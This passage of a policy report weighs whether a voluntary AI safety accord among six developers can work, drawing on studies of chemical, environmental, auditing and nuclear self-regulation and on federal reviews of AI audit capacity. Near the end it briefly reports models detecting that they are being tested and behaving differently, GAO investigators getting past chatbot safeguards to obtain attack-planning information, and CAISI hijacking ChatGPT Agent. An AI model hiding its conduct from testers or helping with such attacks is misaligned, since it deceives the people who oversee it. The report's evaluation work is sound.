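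Real schemes have many members, and Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists three further problems this creates. Adverse selection means that the companies with the most to hide have the most to gain from joining. Moral hazard means that a company may join and then reduce its efforts where nobody can see. Free riding means that a company can benefit from the industry's better reputation without doing any of the work. An early study of the chemical industry, the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, raised the possibility that most companies will comply voluntarily only if somebody forces the free-riding minority to comply too.

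### Pledges in a model of an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) applies this kind of reasoning to developers racing for a large prize. It uses a model, without data from real companies, to work out when pledges would help.

Two developers race through a series of development steps, 100 on average in the main runs. At each step, a developer can take safety precautions at a cost of 1 and move at speed 1, or skip them at no cost and move at speed 1.5. The two split an income of 4 at each step in proportion to their speeds. The prize for finishing first is 10,000, so speed matters far more than the cost of precautions. A winner that skipped precautions has a probability *p* of suffering a disaster and losing everything it gained.

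If both developers skip precautions, they reach the prize 1.5 times as fast but lose it with probability *p*. As a pair, they are better off racing when 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is more than 1, which means *p* is below a third. Now suppose each developer decides alone and thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or to race. If it is safe, it gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against a racing one. If it races, it gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against a racing one, in both cases 1.5 times as fast and with probability 1 − *p*. Being safe is better for it only when *p* is above seven ninths, or about 78%. So when the risk is between 33% and 78%, both developers race even though they would be better off if both were safe.

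Han and colleagues then let the developers sign a pledge to be safe, which takes effect only if both sign. They modelled a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is doing well, and gave them five ways to behave:

- refuse to sign, and race
- refuse to sign, but be safe anyway
- sign, and race anyway
- sign and keep the pledge, but never punish a partner that breaks it
- sign and keep the pledge, and punish a partner that breaks it

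Developers that sign in good faith will race if their rival refuses to sign. Punishment slows both the cheat and the punisher. In the more favourable version, the punisher's speed falls by 0.3 and the cheat's falls by 1, which leaves the cheat at 0.5, slower than an honest rival.

When the risk of disaster is low, developers that openly refuse to sign the pledge and race take over, which is the best outcome for the pair. In the lower part of the range where their interests conflict, signers that punish take over, and at higher risks developers are safe without a pledge. The pledge helps because signers race against developers that refuse to sign, so refusing brings no head start, and signers that cheat are punished. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive. Punishment by an outside institution has similar effects, though weaker ones if the punishment is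 light.

Han and colleagues also tried punishing every developer that raced, whether or not it had promised anything. This suppressed racing even when the risk was low and the pair of developers would have gained from it, which is the over-regulation in the paper's title.

The paper supports the Accord less than its title suggests, because the pledges in it are binding agreements with penalties, and a partner always knows when the other has cheated. In the terms used for Larkfield and Brackwater, Han and colleagues set *q* at 1 and varied the penalty. They suggest legal contracts as a way to enforce such pledges, but the Accord is not a contract.

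The model also uses a narrow measure of social welfare. The only harm from a disaster is the developer's lost earnings, so a 30% chance of disaster counts as a risk worth taking. If a disaster also harmed the public, the range in which open racing is best would shrink, perhaps to nothing. Another problem is that the pledge works partly because signers stop being careful when a rival refuses to sign. In practice, that could mean Google dropping its safety tests because Microsoft stayed out of the Accord, which would be undesirable.

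### A pledge without a penalty

The chemical industry tried something close to a pure pledge. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and in 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's own polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices (King and Lenox, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*).

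The codes specified what companies had to set up but not how much they could pollute. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no numerical target, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress every year, and the chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to verify it. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes.

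King and Lenox could test the programme because federal law had, since 1987, required American factories to report their toxic emissions. They assembled ten years of reports, up to 1996, from 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. The association had 130 members in the sample in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and these members owned about a third of the facilities.

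Large companies and well-known companies were more likely to join, presumably because a bad industry reputation harms them more. Companies that polluted more than expected for their size and sector were also more likely to join, as the theory of adverse selection would predict. After 1990, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

That comparison has the weakness described earlier for the 2023 AI pledges, which is that companies chose whether to join. King and Lenox therefore also compared each company with itself before and after joining or leaving. The estimated effect of membership was still negative but no longer statistically significant. They cautiously concluded that there was no sign of a benefit, without insisting that membership did harm.

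Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticised both parts of this test. The simple comparison could be biased in either direction, because the companies that joined might be ones that find it hard to cut pollution or ones that would have cut it anyway. The before-and-after comparison relies on the few companies that changed membership status, and on production figures so unreliable that a factory whose output fell by 20% might report 0.8, 8 or 80.

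To address this, they looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the factory being studied. If local pressure forces a company such as Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure doesn't directly affect Dow's plant in Louisiana. Comparing Louisiana plants whose owners faced different amounts of pressure elsewhere is therefore closer to an experiment. The comparison works only if cleaning up one plant doesn't teach a company how to clean up its others more cheaply, an assumption they tested statistically.

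The study followed 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. On average, members' plants did not reduce their pollution per employee relative to comparable plants outside the programme. In several versions of the test, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7% to 9% higher. The average plant was cutting this pollution by about 6% a year, so joining set plants back by roughly a year. In the final version of the study, which covered 3,278 plants, members' toxicity-weighted pollution was an estimated 15.9% higher.

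A promise to pollute less could have led to more pollution because membership made it harder for campaigners, investors and courts to single out the bad companies. King and Lenox describe this as a "smoke screen" that makes companies look alike. They also point out that the members were protecting a shared reputation, which a trade association can do by influencing public opinion instead of reducing emissions.

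The programme may still have done some good. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it, in which case a comparison between members and non-members would miss the benefit. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) also applied a similar method to 2,963 plants and found that membership improved safety. Perhaps this is because an explosion makes the news and embarrasses the whole industry, while a slow leak may not. If AI pledges work the same way, they will do more to prevent spectacular failures than gradual or hidden ones.

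### Outside certification with a weak penalty

From 2005, Responsible Care required every member to be certified by an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of accidents in the industry. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that found his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme.

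ISO 14001 is the International Organization for Standardization's standard for how a company manages its effects on the environment. From the start, outside auditors have certified that a company's management system meets the standard. Like Responsible Care, it doesn't limit pollution, and a company that neglects its system risks little more than losing its certificate.

The standard's mild monitoring and penalties, the "weak sword" in the title of one paper, were enough to make a difference in two studies of American factories regulated under the Clean Air Act. Potoski and Prakash (2005) examined nearly 3,700 factories and estimated that certified ones obeyed the law better than they would have without joining. They accounted for each factory's earlier record and the possibility that cleaner factories are more likely to seek certification. In a companion paper on more than 3,000 factories,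 *Covenants with weak swords*, they found that certified factories reduced their emissions more than the others.

Other researchers have found no relationship between ISO 14001 certification and environmental performance. Nemati, Zheng and Hu list four such studies in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*. They suggest that results might differ because heavy polluters may seek a certificate to reduce public pressure and avoid inspections, so that the standard does little to improve their performance or is even associated with higher pollution. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) surveyed voluntary pollution programmes in general and found that some researchers believe the programmes work well, while others believe "with equal conviction" that they are useless or harmful.

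Even the favourable results for ISO 14001 come from factories that already had legal limits on their emissions and inspectors to enforce them. Certification may have helped those factories comply with the law, but the results are much weaker evidence that it would work where there are no legal requirements.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel looked at this directly in 2010, also with factories under the Clean Air Act. They found that companies that had promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Companies were also more likely to follow through if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment, and less likely if they had poor compliance records. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

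### When the company pays its own auditor

Outside audits help only if the auditors report truthfully. The Accord lets each company choose its own auditor, and the best evidence on that arrangement comes from an experiment with textile factories in Gujarat.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution board. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, sampled air and waste water, and reported the readings. As safeguards, the board certified auditors and reviewed them every two years, limited each audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and could revoke an auditor's certificate for a false report. Even so, plants, auditors and the board all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Some auditors sold a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the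 samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to change the arrangement for half of the 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, chosen at random. The other half carried on as before. For two years, the plants in the first half had to accept four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not refuse.
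2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), which covered the cost of a proper audit. The other plants reported paying about 24,000 on average.
3. Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

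The engineers also re-measured a sample of the plants that kept the old system and found that auditors there had often underreported pollution. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 93% of those plants as under the limit, with 73% of all the plants between 75% and 100% of it. The engineers found 59% over the limit and only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, the auditors reported 29% of readings as compliant when they were not.

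Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. They still misreported some results, placing 39% of plants in the narrow band for particles, while the engineers found only 14% there. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly where the new rules applied. This suggests that the old system led auditors to lie, and that the improvement didn't come simply from recruiting better auditors.

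The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the pollution board mainly punishing extreme violations, which gave the dirtiest plants the most to fear from honest reports. After its own inspections, the board threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a plant was at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than one and a half times over.

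The four changes came as a package, so nobody can say for certain which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that they helped, but the researchers did not randomise the bonuses separately. They also warn that auditors and the engineers who checked them might have started to collude if the experiment had run longer than two years. About 30% of plants in both groups filed no audit in a typical year, despite the law. Still, a rough estimate put the benefits at $7,300 a plant and the costs at $1,300.

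The pollution board adopted the study's central idea. 3ie, a funder of the evaluation, reports that the board approved changes in 2012 and cited the study in its revised scheme of January 2015. The new guidelines required auditors to be assigned at random, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the four economists' research network.

As under the Accord, companies in the old system picked and paid their own auditors. Unlike the Accord, the old system made audits compulsory, had a public body certify the auditors, and gave them a numerical limit to check against. The auditors still reported false passes more than a quarter of the time.

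A well-known evaluator hired by OpenAI probably has more reason to be honest than an auditor selling the cheapest available report to a textile plant in Surat. AI evaluators are few, people in the field know them by name, and one caught faking a result would lose most of its standing. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better reasons to be honest when a market has only a few of them, but they add that recent American history suggests that even very concentrated markets don't keep reports reliable without a regulator. The credit rating agencies whose ratings proved unreliable in the 2008 financial crisis were also few and well known.

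### A regulator behind the scenes

Self-regulation has a better reputation in nuclear power. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to set standards for their plants and inspect them. In a book about INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox discuss his findings to explain why the chemical industry did worse.

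They point to several differences. The nuclear industry had even fewer companies. Government regulation limited competition between them, so an operator that spent more on safety didn't lose customers to one that spent less. Rees described the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", which could punish an operator that ignored its peers. INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

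Just two referrals were enough to make INPO's advice worth following. In the pledge game, a penalty of 10 deters cheating even if detection is uncertain, and closing a nuclear plant costs its owner a great deal. An operator that expected such a referral had good reason to fix a problem while it was still private.

The evidence for INPO's success is still weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost every company usually joins a scheme at the same time, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. Nuclear plants may have become safer because of INPO, because of the commission, or because Three Mile Island frightened plant operators. Rees based his conclusion on his close knowledge of how the institute worked, without a statistical test.

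### How far this carries over to a few AI developers

In a summary for the Tuck School, King writes that effective programmes rely on outside coercion, either from campaign groups or from the threat of regulation. They also have clear and impartial checks, often by third parties, and a forum where members can revise the rules. INPO had all three. Gujarat's new system had the first two, and Responsible Care in its early years had only the forum. The Accord has a forum and will have outside checks, though not necessarily impartial ones.

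It matters whether breaking a pledge can lead to a government penalty. The chemical companies were subject to environmental law, and a federal agency could fine them, but a member that neglected the Responsible Care codes reported this only to its trade association. The government can also act against AI developers, as the Commerce Department did in June when it restricted Anthropic's strongest models. But the Accord's auditors report to the company's own board, and nothing in the Accord requires them to pass a bad finding to the Commerce Department or anyone else.

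The small number of AI developers should help self-regulation. Six companies can watch each other more easily than 160, and they share a reputation much as the chemical makers did, because a disaster at one would bring regulation on all of them. Competition makes self-regulation harder. Nuclear operators could share what they learned because they weren't trying to take each other's customers, while an AI developer could lose its lead through a few weeks' delay. The threat of retaliation is also at its weakest among AI developers if they believe Trump's claim that the race has no second place.

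Measurement is a bigger obstacle. Every result about pollution depends on instruments that can measure what comes out of a chimney or drain, and on laws that require companies to report the readings. King and Lenox remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no equivalent to a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. A second evaluator can retest a model, much like the surprise re-measurements in Gujarat, provided that the developer keeps the version the first evaluator saw and gives the second one the same access. But two honest evaluators may get different results, because small changes in how they question a model can change what it does.

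Some of Gujarat's reforms would transfer easily to AI. The six companies could pay fees fixed in advance into a common fund and let a third party assign the auditors. A government body such as CAISI could repeat a sample of the tests. Random assignment would be harder, because there are few qualified evaluators and each would need months to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues anticipated this problem in financial auditing and suggested assigning each auditor for longer than a year. Grading AI audits by how deeply the auditor looked, as some have proposed, would give readers useful information, but even a thorough auditor has a reason to be lenient if the company can dismiss them.

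The dirtiest plants in the experiment probably cleaned up because the auditors' honest reports went to a state board that could cut off their electricity. The experiment therefore doesn't show that better auditors would be enough without a regulator, and nobody has tested what honest audits would achieve if the board couldn't act.

These studies will be hard to repeat on the Accord. King and Lenox had about 1,500 companies, most of them outside the programme, and still could not say with confidence whether membership did harm. The Accord has six signatories and, like the 2023 pledges, few comparable companies outside it.

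## What federal studies found about the capacity for outside checking

An auditor hired under the Accord will need people who understand frontier models, a standard to judge the company against and access to its systems. Federal bodies have studied some of these needs since 2024, but none appears to have counted the country's AI auditors or measured the quality of their work. On 20 November, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of the service's AI publications for Congress, had dozens of titles, some on subjects as specific as robocalls and data centres' water use, but none on auditors or independent verification.

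The existing evidence comes from studies done for other purposes. Most of it is about AI in general or the AI that government agencies buy, and much less is about the few companies that signed the Accord.

### The 2024 stocktaking

In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable. Companies and advocacy groups sent more than 1,400 comments. The NTIA published its conclusions on 27 March 2024. According to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024), the agency called for a system of audits, more transparency, and consequences for developers who misrepresent how their systems work.

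NTIA concluded that the supply of capable evaluators lagged behind the pace of AI. Anthropic had told the agency that talent was concentrated in private AI labs, leaving less for independent evaluation. The largest companies and some elite universities also held most of the computing power, so an outsider might not have the machines to run a serious test. Many organisations also lack the test data that an evaluator may need, for example, to find out whether a system discriminates unlawfully. Even an evaluator with enough people, machines and data might have to sign a nondisclosure agreement that limited what the public could learn.

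AI auditing was also not an established profession. The American Institute of CPAs, which represents accountants, wanted AI auditors to have licences, ethical standards and outside inspection of their work, much as accountants do. NTIA agreed that certification needed to develop, but worried that strict credentials could artificially limit the number of evaluators.

Some commenters wanted to borrow the definition of auditor independence in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which governs financial audits. Others warned that an auditor can pass a formal test of independence and still be captured by the client who pays, as many of Gujarat's certified auditors evidently were. NTIA thought demand for qualified, strictly independent auditors could exceed supply, which would raise costs at least in the short term. Looser standards might produce more auditors but less effective audits.

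The agency pointed to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms. Under the act, an auditor's independence depends partly on what other services it sold the platform in the previous 12 months. A similar rule for AI might exclude an evaluator that had spent the past year helping a developer test its models, although that evaluator would know the models better than most. Mozilla had told the European Commission that few organisations were ready to do the platform audits and that many likely candidates had ties to the industry.

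A request for public comments mostly attracts people with something at stake. Databricks, which sells AI software and might have to undergo mandatory audits, told NTIA that the audit ecosystem "is not mature enough to support mandatory third-party audits". ForHumanity, a charity that provides AI audit services, wanted certification for auditors. The 1,400 comments cannot establish how many auditors existed or how many the country needed, but they are more useful for finding where people with different interests agree. For instance, a paper produced for Google DeepMind called the ecosystem "under-developed", and academics who favour outside audits wanted training, standards and accreditation for auditors.

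Databricks' argument that auditors were too few and too inexperienced for compulsory audits is also a problem for the present policy, because it applies equally to voluntary ones. A bad voluntary audit does less damage to the company, because nobody loses a licence over it, but it can mislead the public just as badly.

### What became of the recommendations

The federal government did not create the system of audits that NTIA wanted and was still relying on the companies' promises in late 2026, although some members of Congress had taken up the idea of audits. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June discussion draft from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a section on audits by "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would check developers. Obernolte and Lori Trahan then introduced part of the draft as a bill. It would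 require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

NTIA also wanted the government to share computing power and data with researchers through a National AI Research Resource. The National Science Foundation had already launched a pilot, as directed by Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked. Shared computing helps people who study models they can download much more than it helps auditors who need a developer's permission to examine a closed one.

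To increase the supply of experts, NTIA recommended investing more in training students in statistics, computer science, engineering and perhaps the humanities. A student who began a four-year degree in 2024, the year of the recommendation, would not graduate until 2028.

Certification has made more progress, mostly through private organizations. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard for AI management systems, ISO 42001, in December 2023. When NTIA reported three months later, ISO was still developing another, ISO 42006, for the bodies that audit and certify those systems. Some firms now sell accredited AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune opinion piece about a "giant loophole" in the Accord, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs one of these firms and would benefit if the Accord required accreditation, but her business shows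 that AI developers can already hire accredited assessors of some kind.

These certificates may have the same limits as ISO 14001, the environmental standard. An auditor certifies that a company has a system for managing risk, which is useful but doesn't establish whether a particular model can break into a bank. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) was still proposing a body to accredit and fund evaluators in September, two and a half years after NTIA's report. It argued that safety claims about AI "still rely entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies choose. That is slightly too strong, because CAISI also tests models, though only when developers agree.

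### Agencies as customers

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), its staff spent 18 months studying 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. They read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials responsible. They also interviewed Commerce Department officials, mainly about the work of NIST.

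Officials at all five agencies told GAO they had too little access to data scientists, software engineers and other experts. At Veterans Affairs, staff buying a system to help assess benefit claims struggled to write good criteria for choosing between vendors. At the federal cybersecurity agency, a shortage of data scientists and security experts delayed work on a system that detects unusual network activity.

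All five agencies also had trouble deciding how to test AI, both before and after buying it. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests did not yet exist because AI services are too varied and complex. NIST's job includes developing ways to measure AI, so its officials had little reason to exaggerate the gap. But a good test of a single ability, such as hacking, would still be useful to an auditor of a frontier developer, who doesn't need one test that works for chatbots, drone targeting and benefit claims.

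The contracts sometimes prevented testing altogether. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities plan for disasters. They used an existing contract to meet a deadline, then found they couldn't require the vendor to test the system after the purchase. An auditor under the Accord could have the same problem, because its rights depend on its contract with the company.

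GAO also found that agencies were losing what they had learned. FEMA officials noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor but kept no record for other officials who might use the same contract. Four agencies had no rule requiring staff to collect such lessons, and all four accepted GAO's recommendation to introduce one.

Some officials improved with practice. The first contracts for Maven, a military programme that uses AI to find potential targets in images, had few AI requirements, and managers found they couldn't hold vendors to account. They wrote stricter requirements into later contracts and gave several vendors small contracts to try out their systems before committing to larger ones.

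GAO chose the 13 purchases to cover a wide range and warned that they do not represent all federal purchases. Its finding that all five agencies shared the same problems is also weaker than it sounds, because GAO listed the problems that most of the agencies had raised and then checked that list with all five. When asked about a problem, officials may confirm it even if they would not have raised it themselves.

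The study also concerns a different kind of check. An agency that buys a chatbot wants to know whether it works for its staff and is worth the price, while an auditor under the Accord has to judge whether a company such as OpenAI would notice if one of its models began hacking someone. Private audit firms may also not have the same shortage of experts as agencies, because they might be able to pay more than the government does.

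Most of GAO's other recent work on AI has also looked at agencies. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) catalogued the requirements that federal laws and orders place on agencies. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) called for action on skills gaps at the Internal Revenue Service, which had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025. But a report released in November 2026, *Artificial Intelligence: Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, examined the developers' own products. GAO's investigators got past the safeguards of four widely used chatbots and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. GAO acknowledged that the tests captured one point in time and were too few to compare the companies, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

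### Monitoring models after release

The federal study closest to the Accord's subject came from CAISI. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) examined how people monitor AI after its release. They wrote that their findings were particularly relevant to frontier generative AI, unlike GAO's work on purchasing.

They explained that testing before release mostly takes place in controlled conditions and misses much of what happens in real use. A model can respond differently to the same input, and users will try things that no tester thought of. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. Someone therefore has to keep monitoring models after release.

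CAISI held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and by specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Its staff also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme, and the team did the same with passages from the papers.

Rao and colleagues found that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology for monitoring were "nascent". Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, including how to run field studies and track incidents. Organisations shared too little information about their data, model components and incidents, and struggled to hire people with the right skills. Basic questions were also unsettled, including who should do the monitoring, how often, and how much of it to automate.

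This matters for the Accord because it requires an outsider to assess whether a company's monitoring works. There is no accepted method for monitoring a frontier model that an auditor could hold the company to, so the auditor will probably fall back on the company's own method.

The workshops took place about a year and a half before the auditors' deadline, and Rao and colleagues noted that the market for monitoring tools was growing quickly. They started with 23 papers and added more by following citations and taking suggestions from workshop participants, so the collection may lean towards work the participants already knew. More importantly, a literature review covers only published work, and Google or Anthropic may have much better monitoring than anything in the 87 papers. The study is therefore good evidence that shared methods are missing, but weak evidence about any one developer's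 private practices.

When CAISI published the study in March 2026, four of its eight authors no longer worked at NIST. People change jobs for many reasons, but the government needs to keep specialists like these to write the missing guidance.

### Standards that are still drafts

NIST is trying to fill some of these gaps. In slides dated 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) told its outside advisory committee that CAISI had published draft guidelines on automated evaluations and was taking comments until the end of that month. The guidelines are meant to make results more valid and easier for others to reproduce. CAISI had also published a document on the statistics of evaluation and planned guidelines on the security of AI agents.

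A formal standard for testing was further off. NIST writes early texts, which it calls "zero drafts", meant to speed up the work of private standards organisations. For testing and evaluation, it had released only an outline. NIST still had to write the full text, revise it with the public's help and submit it to a standards organisation, which would then begin its own process. International agreement was also at an early stage. In February, NIST (2026) reported a "preliminary consensus" from talks on automated evaluation among an international network, outside experts and industry.

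The slides end with questions for the committee, one of which asks how NIST could speed up its recruitment of talented AI researchers.

In the summer of 2026 NIST launched Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests models on data their developers have never seen. If test questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may score well because it has seen the answers. Bordoloi (2026), in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*, reported that NIST keeps the data in a sealed environment. Developers submit their models voluntarily.

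AITE gives every model the same test and publishes the results, which is the kind of common measure that Accord auditors lack. But it began with image analysis in three fields, one of them quantum science, and does not yet cover hacking, weapons or models that escape their developers' control. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST warned against reading much into early scores because the programme had few datasets, and that NIST said publishing a result was not a government endorsement.

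Developers don't want to hand over their models, and evaluators don't want to reveal their test questions. For another project, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on data that its owner keeps private. They will study how to evaluate a system while the model, the data or the test stays secret, according to NIST's *Announcement*. If this works, it could remove one of the better reasons a company has for refusing a thorough audit, but it won't help if the company simply doesn't want one.

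Nobody in the federal government has the job of checking private AI auditors. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses a new name for CAISI, lists six tasks for the center, including helping industry develop voluntary standards, signing voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The list does not include accrediting private auditors or re-examining their work, as the PCAOB does for accountants.

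CAISI would probably need more money to take this on. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls that too little to assess models systematically. The think tank campaigns for compulsory vetting, so it has a reason to stress how little CAISI can do. But the budget is small compared with the $1 billion that EY alone invested in improving its audits.

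The Congressional Research Service found similar gaps in the June 2026 order on pre-release review. Its analysts work from laws and official documents, which show what powers and funds officials have but not how well they use them. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing funds and does not make clear what resources the benchmarking would have or which organisations should do which parts of it. The review could also miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined the covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days was too short. Earlier agreements that gave NIST access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic did not cover every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the tests. The service left it to Congress to decide whether to make testing compulsory.

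### Whether demand will create supply

One reply is that auditors will appear once there is demand for them. NTIA made a version of this argument in 2024, when it suggested that market demand could show students that checking AI was a viable career. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, published in the Washington Examiner, made the argument more forcefully. It says the strongest independent work comes from a few small organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. It argues that licensing private verifiers would turn this work into an industry and attract investment and talent.

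This argument has some merit. Firms such as Desai's already sell AI assurance, and the managers of Maven became better at checking AI because they had to keep buying it. The shortage may also matter less for the Accord than the federal studies suggest. NTIA was considering AI systems across the whole economy, which could need thousands of auditors. The Accord covers six companies, all among the richest in the world. A few dozen very good people at each might be enough, and the companies could afford to pay them.

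Demand for audits produces whatever kind buyers will pay for. Gujarat's compulsory audits created plenty of demand, but some auditors sold reports for less than the cost of taking the samples. Developers that want to find their own faults will pay for a thorough audit, while those that only want a certificate by New Year will look for someone who can produce one. The Accord creates demand for both kinds of audit and has no test for telling them apart. Under the Examiner's proposal, a licensing authority could turn bad verifiers away.

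More funding also can't quickly produce testing methods that nobody has worked out. The Examiner's contributor admitted that the tests "don't exist yet" and that nobody can say how much testing is enough to call a model safe. AI companies and outside evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) agreed that evaluation science was far from able to ensure that AI always behaves as intended. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less accurate as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents working together. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) called it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to. These sources work on evaluation or campaign about it and may want more funding for it, but their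 views match what NIST officials told GAO.

New methods could come faster if evaluators had more work, since people usually learn to audit by doing audits. That would be a reason to start with imperfect audits, as the Accord does, provided that somebody records what the auditors miss. GAO could do this recording with its existing methods, by asking the six companies for their audit contracts, comparing what each auditor was allowed to see, and repeating a sample of the tests. But because the Accord is voluntary, GAO might need the companies' permission.

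## Who examines frontier models now, and with what access

A few organisations were already testing frontier models while federal officials were recording a shortage of people who can check AI. By November 2026, four of these organisations had agreements to work inside OpenAI. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) are government offices, and the private evaluators are mostly small non-profits. All of them need the developer's permission, so what they can find out depends on the terms they negotiate.

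### The government offices

By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024, as Haven described in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (2024). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined by 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and CAISI had renegotiated the older agreements to fit instructions from the Commerce Secretary. Meta and Nvidia, which later signed the Accord, were not among the five.

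Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to write an attack tool may still be able to write one, and an examiner who sees only the refusal can't tell how dangerous the model would be if someone bypassed its safeguards. CAISI can also test in classified settings, with specialists from other agencies. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements, including some of unreleased models.

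OpenAI described one of these tests in detail in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In July 2025 CAISI's staff found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. They first thought OpenAI's other protections made both useless to an attacker, but when they combined the vulnerabilities with a way of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, a summary of the company's account.

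This is an example of a working check, but OpenAI chose whether to publish it. NIST's announcement gives the total number of evaluations but does not list the models, the faults or how developers responded. Readers cannot calculate from it how often CAISI finds a serious fault or how often developers ignore its findings.

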